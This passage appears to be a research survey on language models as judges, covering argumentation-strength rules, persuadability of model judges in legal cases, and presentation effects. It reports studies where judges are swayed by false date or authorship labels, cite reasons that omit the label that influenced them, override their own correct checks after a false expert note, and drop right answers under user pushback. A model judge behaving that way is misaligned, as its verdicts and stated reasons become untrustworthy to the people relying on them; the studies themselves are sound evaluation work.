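The model may also have been right. GPT-2's speeches could flow well even when their arguments were weak, and the judges were less harsh on speeches that a program had assembled from human-written arguments. One would expect this if the judges gave the arguments more weight than the annotators did, but there is no way to check with only one score per speech.

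The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and the best judge from each of five model families rated them above the human experts' speeches. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B also rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher. However, no people rated the new speeches, and the comparison was uneven because the human speeches are transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's are tidy essays with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. A judge that marks down the untidiness of spoken language would score the essays higher even if their arguments were no better.

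All of these were opening speeches, so nobody had yet replied to them. In a full debate, a judge also has to keep track of which points the other side has answered.

### Computing strength from a network

One way to keep track of a debate is to draw it as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. The simplest formal rules determine only whether each argument is accepted or rejected. Rules called gradual semantics instead give each argument a strength, usually between 0 and 1. An argument starts with a base score, its strength before anyone responds, and the rule adjusts this score according to the strengths of its attackers and supporters. These may have attackers and supporters of their own, so the calculation starts with the arguments nobody has responded to and works towards the main claim.

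A rule called DF-QuAD comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It works as follows, in the form given by *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026):

1. Subtract each attacker's strength from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from 1. This is the combined attack.
2. Do the same for the supporters to get the combined support. If there are none, it is 0.
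3. If the attack exceeds the support by an amount d, multiply the base score by 1 − d. If the support exceeds the attack by d, move the base score a fraction d of the way towards 1.

Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, attackers with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, and one supporter with a strength of 0.4:

- combined attack = 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9
- combined support = 0.4
- d = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
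- final strength = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

An earlier rule, QuAD, calculates one score from the attackers alone and another from the supporters alone, then averages them. Here the two scores are 0.05 and 0.70, so the final strength is 0.375. If an argument has attackers but no supporters, QuAD uses only the attacker score.

As Rago and colleagues point out, this means a small change can make QuAD's scores jump. Without its supporter, the argument in the example would have a strength of 0.05 under either rule. Adding a supporter with a strength of 0.01 would raise that to about 0.28 under QuAD, but only to 0.055 under DF-QuAD. Rago and colleagues think each rule may suit some applications, but it is hard to see why such a weak supporter should make so much difference in a debate.

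Unlike a model's overall impression of a debate, a fixed rule for combining arguments has properties that one can prove. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses DF-QuAD to combine arguments written by a model, and proves that raising a supporting argument's base score never lowers the strength of the claim it supports.

The rule relies on the network being drawn sensibly. If two people make the same objection in different words, and each version has a strength of 0.8, DF-QuAD combines them into an attack of 0.96, as if the repetition were extra evidence.

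### Do models rank arguments as the rule does?

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that see only the text of a debate rank its arguments as a formal rule would. They used the QuAD rule, with a base score of 0.5 for every argument.

They took 19 debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various policies, with an average of 13 arguments each. They also used the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, which contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Human annotators had already marked the attacks and supports. The researchers removed these links, showed the arguments in their original order to four models, and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. These are the average Spearman correlations with QuAD's rankings:

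| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three examples with the reasoning shown | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The models did worse on longer debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the shortest act of the play and 0.33 and 0.28 for the two longer acts. Argument length also mattered when the models had only the plain instruction. On DebatePedia, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments and 0.24 for the longest, with a low of 0.11 in between. The best prompt largely removed this difference.

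To test the effect of order, the researchers rearranged the arguments but kept the same attacks and supports between them. Reordering doesn't change QuAD's scores, but it made Llama 3 70B's rankings worse. With the best prompt, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the flow of the conversation than on the underlying network. People might also struggle with a conversation in which replies no longer follow what they reply to.

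Some of the errors probably came from misreading who was answering whom. When the researchers asked the models to list the links in the DebatePedia debates, their average F1 score was 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. The prompts that helped with this task also helped with the ranking.

A low correlation with QuAD isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement, however. Every argument had the same base score, so the content of the arguments didn't affect QuAD's results. For example, two opposing arguments in a debate about random breath tests for drivers had the same base score. The argument for the tests was based on a report that alcohol-related crashes were 20% lower in American states with sobriety checkpoints. The argument against them was that many countries have had random tests for some time without a real fall in drink-driving.

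QuAD gives the first argument 0.25, because another argument attacks it, and the second 0.75, because another supports it. This order is defensible, since the supporting argument cites a survey from Maryland that found no deterrent effect. But QuAD would have given the same scores whatever that argument cited. A judge that weighed the evidence and preferred the first argument would lose marks.

Four of the eight arguments in this debate tie at 0.5, but the models still had to rank them. The models were prompted to consider logical strength as well as the links, but QuAD uses only the links, so some of the improvement from solved examples may have come from showing the models what the researchers wanted. The four models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

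### GRASP: local judgements and a fixed rule

In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a model judges only how strongly one argument attacks another, and a fixed rule turns these judgements into a ranking.

They avoid overall verdicts because different models give different ones. They had language models write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, arranged these into 300 debates of 20 or 40 arguments, and asked six other models to rank the arguments in each debate. Kendall's tau between two models averaged only 0.31 to 0.34, which means that two models typically ordered about one in three pairs of arguments differently. For example, the models ranked one argument, that requiring warrants for police searches would put the power to search under independent oversight, anywhere from 5th to last out of 20. The models agreed even less when given either of two more detailed prompts.

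GRASP replaces the overall ranking with these steps:

1. The model scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly each argument attacks each of the others. A debate with 20 arguments requires 380 scores.
2. An argument counts as defending another if it attacks one of its attackers.
3. Every argument starts with a strength of 1. The rule then recalculates the strengths until they settle, using the formula below.

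strength = (1 + β × total defence) / (1 + α × total attack)

The constants α and β set how much attacks and defences affect an argument's strength. Each attack or defence also counts in proportion to the current strength of the argument it comes from, so an argument that has been weakened has less effect on others.

Misra and colleagues work through a network of four arguments that fits Pollock's swans, with one speaker added. Herbert's testimony attacks "all swans are white" with a score of 1. Simon's remark that Herbert is incompetent attacks the testimony, also with a score of 1. The new speaker casts slight doubt on Simon's remark, with a score of 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the strengths settle at:

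| Argument | Strength |
|---|---|
| The slight doubt about Simon's remark | 1.00 |
| All swans are white | 0.84 |
| Simon's remark | 0.77 |
| Herbert's testimony | 0.65 |

The rule restores much of the swan claim's strength because Simon has weakened Herbert's testimony. But the slight doubt about Simon ranks highest, only because nobody has attacked it.

#### Why the models agree more

With GRASP, the average tau between two models rose to 0.62, and they disagreed on only one pair of arguments in five. Five of the six models now ranked the argument about warrants first, and the other ranked it second. Explaining to the models what GRASP measures and then asking for an overall ranking raised agreement only slightly, to 0.39, in the 40-argument debates, and lowered it to 0.06 in the others.

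The improvement is real, but it may come largely from asking an easier question. GRASP's rankings nearly match a list of the arguments from least to most attacked, with a correlation of about −0.96 between rank by strength and total incoming attack. In one variant of the method, the correlation was almost exactly −1, so tracing which arguments defended which hardly affected the order. Agreement between the models was still about 0.60 under this variant, so defences contributed little to it, although they did help GRASP give the intended order on small artificial networks.

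Models can also agree on a bad ranking, as they did in a debate about giving young people's votes more weight. One argument in favour is that secure blockchain platforms could count the weighted votes. With all six models, GRASP ranked it among the top three of 40 arguments, while the models' direct rankings put it between 17th and 39th. The argument barely addresses whether young people should have more say, so opponents have little reason to contradict it. The direct rankings vary widely, but they seem more accurate than GRASP's consistently high ones.

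GRASP measures how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made in the debate, so a bad argument that everyone has ignored scores well. Misra and colleagues state explicitly that it does not measure truth, persuasiveness or good writing.

### Mistaken local judgements

A fixed rule also passes on errors in the scores it receives. In the Aunt Dahlia example, three experts thought the objection to premise 1 was worthless, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength. If the position has a base score of 0.5 and this is the only attack on it, DF-QuAD leaves the position at 0.5 when the objection's strength is 0, but cuts it to 0.05 when the strength is 0.9. If several models made the same mistake about the objection, they would also agree about the position, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

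Misra and colleagues checked the attack scores against 12 pages from iDebate, a website that pairs each point with a counterpoint written by a person. Models gave the paired counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the other arguments on the page. The paired counterpoint received the highest attack score for only 23% of the points, and was among the top five for 67%. The remaining cases aren't necessarily mistakes, because some of the other arguments may have been stronger attacks.

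This shows that the models can usually recognise when one argument opposes another, but not that they can judge how strong the opposition is. Under the instructions, an argument scored 1 if it either directly contradicted another or strongly refuted it. A flat denial could therefore score as high as a refutation, even though the LMCA rubric treats bare disagreement as a weak kind of objection.

In another test, GRASP predicted which side human voters had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Misra and colleagues see this as evidence that withstanding attacks is different from being persuasive. They may be right, but poor attack scores could explain the result equally well, since the scores in this test came from RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, and the other rules they tried did no better than 51%.

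#### How much better inputs help

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the inputs matter. Han and colleagues asked 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates from six collections. Most were about who won, so the right answer often depended on persuasion rather than truth.

They started with the method from *Argumentative Large Language Models*, in which a model writes arguments for and against an answer and DF-QuAD combines them. They then improved the inputs to DF-QuAD in three ways. The model based its arguments on what the speakers had said, and it scored each argument's quality separately from its relevance to its target. They also replaced the answer's base score of 0.5 with one from a second model, which specialises in giving probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

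| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original method | 64.6% |
| With arguments based on the speakers | 72.4% |
| Also with separate scores for arguments and links | 74.8% |
| Also with a base score from the second model | 78.4% |
| Same final network, but a model gives the verdict | 75.1% |
| First model asked directly | 74.4% |
| Second model asked directly | 77.0% |

The rule was DF-QuAD throughout, with only link weights added, so better inputs account for nearly all of the 14-percentage-point improvement. With the original inputs, the rule did much worse than asking the model directly.

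Given the same final network, the rule was 3.3 points more accurate than a model that weighed everything itself. But the whole procedure was only 1.4 points better than asking the second model directly, and the gains came mainly from questions on which that model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the procedure corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

One of the questions was whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won over more of the audience. The second model put the probability at 0.385, but the network raised it to 0.526, which gave the right answer. About a quarter of that rise came from two links in the network, both rebuttals that questioned how far emotional anecdotes would sway undecided listeners. Without them, the score would have been 0.492 and the answer wrong. A score that close to 0.5 deserves little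 confidence, but anyone who doubts it can at least find the two links and dispute them.

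## Deciding between opposed legal arguments

Unlike a debate judge, a court has to decide which side is right rather than who argued better, but good lawyers may still sway it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far good advocates sway model judges. Four models argued opposite sides of real legal disputes. Three of these models and several others then judged who should win.

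### The cases, advocates and judges

The study uses 15 cases, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Every case had at least one dissenting judge, which Suttle and Lillis take as a sign that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

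The US cases come from a set of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. In one of them, Colorado refused to release the names of people facing traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who wanted to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme sued, citing free speech and the tradition of open criminal records. The state cited the privacy of people who had only been accused. Judges can reasonably differ on a key question in the case, which was whether the restriction went further than necessary.

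The advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had differed in persuasiveness in early tests. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For half of its arguments, each model was given only the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it was also given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

Most of the 20 judges came in pairs that used the same model, with one set to reason more than the other. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and named a winner. The advocates were assigned to the parties at random.

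### Measuring persuadability

If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half its trials, because chance would put it on the more favoured side about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from that:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50 / 200, or 0.25. The score is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

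With more advocates, the differences are added up before dividing. Suppose there are three advocates and each pair meets 100 times, with results of 60–40, 80–20 and 65–35. The differences are 20, 60 and 30, so the overall score is 110 / 600, or about 0.18. The more successful advocate in a pair therefore wins 68% of the time on average.

With about 100 trials per pair, as in the study, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 rather than 0, because the formula counts a chance lead for either advocate as persuasion.

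Every judge favoured some advocates more than chance can explain. Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the least persuasive, usually GPT-4o, 63% to 91% of the time.

### One advocate or two

A judge can get a low score because it has its own view of the case or because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis also tested the judges with one advocate. Each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then saw the facts again with GPT-5.1's argument for the party it had ruled against. These are results for six of the judges:

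| Judge | Overall persuadability, two advocates | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
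| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Magistral and GPT-5-nano look as independent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they hear two advocates, but they nearly always give way when they hear only one. A judge that hears one advocate can change its verdict by going along with whatever it reads, while a judge that hears two has to compare their arguments. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the small models score low with two advocates because they compare arguments badly and decide partly at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does seem to form its own views, since it clearly leaned towards one party in 13 of the 15 cases.

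Surprisingly, however, Claude seems to have been more willing to abandon the side it preferred from the facts when GPT-4o defended that side. When GPT-5.1 argued unopposed, it changed Claude's verdict only 11% of the time. When GPT-5.1 argued against GPT-4o with Claude as the judge, it won 73% of the trials. GPT-5.1 should have been on the side Claude already preferred in about half of all these trials. Even if it won every one of that half, it must also have won about 46% of the trials in which it argued against Claude's preference.

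Claude may generate the missing counterarguments itself when it reads only one advocate, but treat a weak defence as the best available when it reads two. If so, a side could do worse with a poor advocate than with none. The study did not test this explanation.

These one-advocate figures all come from fresh conversations. When the conversation included the judge's own first answer, the Claude set-ups changed their verdicts 55% to 88% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy.

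### Order effects

To measure order effects, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed 11% to 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Three judges significantly favoured the party they read first, and five favoured the party they read second. The other twelve favoured neither position consistently, but their verdicts also changed.

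Some of these changes are random. Given only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its usual verdict on a case 97% of the time, so two such runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. That much randomness can't explain the 18% of its verdicts that changed with the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this test, reached its usual verdict 92% of the time. Two of its runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, so the 11% that changed may not be an order effect.

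### Legal content and rhetorical form

GPT-5.1 might win because it finds better legal points, which can improve a judge's decision, or because it presents the same points more convincingly, which adds no information.

If the content of arguments matters, showing every advocate the real lawyers' arguments should help those that had missed good points and narrow the gaps between advocates. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

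The researchers also had GPT-4o argue against itself, showing the lawyers' arguments to only one side, and did the same with GPT-5.1. For both models, the better-informed side won more often with each of four judges, about 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. This suggests that the content of the lawyers' arguments helps, especially when the advocate is weak. Suttle and Lillis put the probability of getting all eight results by chance at 0.4%. That is too low if the four judges read the same arguments, as they did in the main experiment, because a set of arguments that happened to favor the better-informed side would have helped it with every judge.

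The rest of GPT-5.1's advantage may come from rhetoric, but it may also come from applying the same points to the facts better, which is part of an argument's strength. Having a model rewrite GPT-4o's arguments in GPT-5.1's style, without changing the reasoning, would better isolate the effect of style.

The content of arguments may also affect how models decide. Models were more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, and they probably know more American law. Suttle and Lillis reason that rhetoric alone should work equally well on cases from both countries. But with only five cases from each, the particular cases could explain the difference.

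#### Number and variety of arguments

Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the separate arguments in each submission and classified the first, last and main ones by whether they appealed to the wording of the law, its purpose, its fit with the rest of the legal system, or precedent.

Submitting more arguments helped with some judges and hurt with others. The advocate with more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen set-ups as judges, but only 43% to 45% with the two Gemini 3 Pro set-ups. The argument counts are rough, since two human annotators agreed on the number of arguments in just one of 50 submissions. Using several types of argument made even less difference, with a significant effect for only three of the 20 judges.

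Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1 made purpose its main argument in 36% of submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates. This may have contributed to its success. But advocates may also rely on the law's purpose when the wording is against them. Assigning advocates a type of argument in an experiment could separate these explanations.

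### What two law graduates thought

Two law graduates served as the human experts. They read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair by different models for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, or 56%, with a kappa of 0.12. This is about as often as members of the public agreed about arguments for banning single-use plastics. The advocates won these shares of their comparisons:

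| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, though chance could explain the second graduate's preference. Neither graduate put GPT-4o last, but the model judges consistently ranked it least persuasive.

Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to features that the graduates did not consider important. That may be right, but the graduates' choices are too noisy to rule out that GPT-4o's arguments really were the worst. Each figure is based on 90 comparisons, so the first graduate's 44% could plausibly be between 34% and 55%. The graduates were predicting what would persuade a judge, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a model recognises strong arguments.

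### How persuadable a judge should be

A hearing is pointless if the judge never changes its ruling in response to argument, but a judge that always sides with the better advocate applies no view of the law of its own. Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct score between these extremes. A single score would also treat a judge that changes its ruling because of a new legal point the same as one that changes it because of better phrasing.

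Hearing both sides can improve a model's verdicts. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models decided 100 Chinese civil cases, once from the facts alone and once after a simulated trial. Another model scored how well their verdicts matched the real judgments, and the scores were 2% to 7% higher after the trial.

But *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) raises the worry that persuadability favours whoever can afford the better advocate. It adds that nobody knows whether human judges are any less persuadable, because no one has run the experiment on them.

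In two experiments, language models followed clear law more consistently than US federal judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 judges read both sides' briefs about a car accident and decided which state's law applied. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always did. In Posner and Saran's other study, *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o upheld a sympathetic defendant's war-crimes conviction in all 25 runs when precedent supported it, compared with 40% of judges. Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes GPT-4o the better judge, since some legal theorists think judges should sometimes depart from precedent. Neither experiment varied the quality of the advocates, so a skilled advocate could still persuade a model to decide an easy case wrongly.

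#### Without an agreed right answer

The courts' decisions are a poor standard for these 15 cases because the judges disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sided with the party that won in court in six of the 13 cases where it had a clear preference. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 cases, three models from 2024 agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers to identical questions, but a legal expert who reviewed pairs of these answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each consideration.

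Suttle and Lillis's results still imply a limit on the judges' accuracy. Suppose each case has one right answer, which depends only on the facts and the law. The stronger advocate will then be on the right side in about half of the trials. DeepSeek 3.1 sided with the stronger advocate in about 90% of the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, so it must have been wrong in at least about 40% of them and right in at most about 60%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit is 77%. Some of these errors would be excusable, for instance if the weaker advocate failed to mention a decisive precedent and the judge had no other information about it.

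Reversing the order of the arguments also gives a minimum error rate. Different arguments can't explain a changed verdict here, because the judge reads the same ones both times. If the verdict changes, one of the two must be wrong. Claude's verdict changed in 18% of these trials, so at least 9% of its verdicts were wrong. If a case has no single right answer, these minimums don't apply, but the outcome still depends on which side the judge read first.

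## How presentation and pushback change a verdict

Besides swapping the order of two arguments, researchers can test how presentation affects a judge's verdict by changing a text's label, adding an explanation to an answer, or having a user raise an objection instead of showing it to the model beside its own answer. Apart from random variation between runs, any change in the verdict must come from the change in presentation, so researchers don't have to decide which argument is stronger.

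### Labels for date and source

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave two judges false labels for when a text was written or who wrote it. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when its label was 2025 and the other answer's was 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in only 42. The difference of 30 percentage points measures its preference for the newer label. These are the shifts for each judge:

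| Preferred label | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be due to chance. GPT-4o also preferred answers by a "human expert" over those from an unknown source by 18 points.

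The judges gave a brief reason for every verdict. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more kinds of label and six judges, none newer than 2025. Date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little effect.

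Two of the six judges often mentioned the labels when they compared factual answers, but these mentions were a poor guide to what had influenced them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and the author's ethnicity in 46%, but the date shifted its judgments by 32 points and the ethnicity by only 3. The date also shifted GPT-4o's judgments by 30 points, though its explanations never mentioned it.

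A label can also change how a judge describes the text itself. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared literary passages by people and by language models. They chose the model-written passages 25.8 percentage points more often when the labels wrongly credited a human. When they explained their choices, they praised or criticised the same features of a passage depending on its label.

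Using a label is sometimes reasonable, because an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right about something the judge can't check. These reasons apply less to short stories, because the judge can see the whole work. But the average shift across all labels and all six judges was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points).

Models do not simply defer to scientists, and the effect of naming a speaker depends on how well that speaker fits the text. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people found empty, spiritual-sounding statements more credible when they were attributed to a scientist. Models found them more credible when they were attributed to a spiritual leader, in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. But the models rated the spiritual leader much lower for equally empty statements that used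 the vocabulary of physics.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five small models compared two summaries by the same language model, one labelled as coming from an older machine-learning method. The labels shifted 29% to 51% of the probability of a verdict towards the summary the labels favoured. Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift for all five models.

#### Newer judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They counted how many verdicts each change in presentation flipped, then subtracted the number that flipped when they sent the same prompt again.

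One test put a leading model's name on the worse of two answers and an old model's name on the better one. This changed 1 to 6 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6 for GPT-4o. Claiming that most people preferred the worse answer also changed 1 to 6 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges. The prompt told the judges not to favour particular names, so their effect might be larger without that instruction. Date labels were not tested.

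*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also found a small effect. Models rated a text's reliability about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label credited it to their own source. They corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so that test was too easy to reveal a difference.

### Judges that can check the evidence

Even a judge that can check the facts can be swayed by another person's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and open files to see whether an AI agent had completed a task. They ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict, then repeated this with a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

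In one case, an agent had to move a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the agent a score of 0.99. When the prompt included the expert's note, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert, lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

The judges often had conclusive evidence of their own, so they had less reason to rely on an expert's opinion than a judge that had found nothing conclusive. In 67% of one Claude judge's wrongly changed verdicts and 75% of the other's, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion before overriding it, according to a language model that classified the cases.

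The Claude judges changed more correct verdicts when they investigated for longer. This may be because harder tasks take longer, not because investigating makes a judge more suggestible.

Notes that stated a conclusion had a much larger effect than notes that only asked the judge to check something. Brown and colleagues also tried simple countermeasures, which prevented some of the harmful changes but also led judges to ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

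### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

An explanation gives a judge reasons to examine, which a label does not. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 judges whether proposed answers to questions about images were right. The images included charts and medical images, and 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. The judges always saw the image, and the researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. These are the averages:

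| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plausible explanations led a judge to accept 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called definitely incorrect. When the answers instead came with generic text that gave no reason to believe them, it accepted only 10%.

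The judges also accepted errors on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easier questions, they answered correctly 93% of the time on average, but persuasive arguments still lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Rhetoric seems to have contributed little. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques but worked no better than plain justifications, and the techniques that relied more on rhetoric were no more effective than the rest. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when it came with generic text, and much more likely to when it came with an explanation taken from a different question. They were therefore responding to reasons specific to the answer, though they often accepted those reasons when the image contradicted them.

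#### Leniency and discrimination

When the judges saw explanations, they rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They might have become worse at telling the two apart, or they might have become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of how correct it is. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for wrong answers and one, further up the scale, for right answers. The distance between the curves' centres is the judge's discriminability, d′. The judge accepts an answer if the impression is above some threshold. The criterion, c, is this threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, so a negative c means that the judge is lenient.

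Both numbers can be calculated from the rejection rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose three judges each assess 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

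| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| More lenient | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Less discerning | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |

The lenient judge accepts more wrong answers than the less discerning judge, but it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as the original judge does. Its accuracy hardly falls because it also accepts more right answers.

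The judges of image questions resembled the lenient judge. Depending on the kind of explanation, their criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while their discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the change.

Cai and colleagues describe this as the judges lowering their bar for acceptance. The formulas would give the same result if the bar stayed the same and the explanations made every answer seem more correct by the same amount. This second interpretation seems at least as likely, since every explanation supported its answer.

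Researchers could correct for the shift by requiring a higher rating before they accepted an answer, but this would work only if every answer came with an equally plausible explanation. Otherwise, the higher threshold would penalise answers without explanations.

Discriminability also hardly rose, which is disappointing because an explanation for a wrong answer often contains a mistake that a careful judge could find. Explanations did help GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected 28% of wrong answers without them and 34% to 39% with them, while rejecting slightly fewer right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The other 12 judges all rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, and so did Luna on a separate set of questions.

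Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, reduced the problem on average, but the effect varied by judge. The instruction to be conservative raised the rate at which one model rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

### Objections from users

In a conversation, an objection often comes from the person the model is supposed to help, after the model has committed to an answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models treat such an objection differently from one they evaluate as a judge.

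In one study, eight models answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic and other subjects. For each model, the researchers selected questions on which another model disagreed with it, so that the first model was right on about half of them and the other model was right on the rest. The other model's answer and reasoning then served as an objection. In one condition, the objection came as the user's next message. In the other, the model saw the question afresh, with its original answer and the objection side by side, and had to choose the more accurate one.

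| Model | Gave up a right answer: conversation | Gave up a right answer: side by side | Gave up a wrong answer: conversation | Gave up a wrong answer: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 13% | 49% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 16% | 48% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67% | 56% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% | 22% | 46% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 43% | 92% | 70% |
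| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 26% | 81% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 36% | 89% | 71% |
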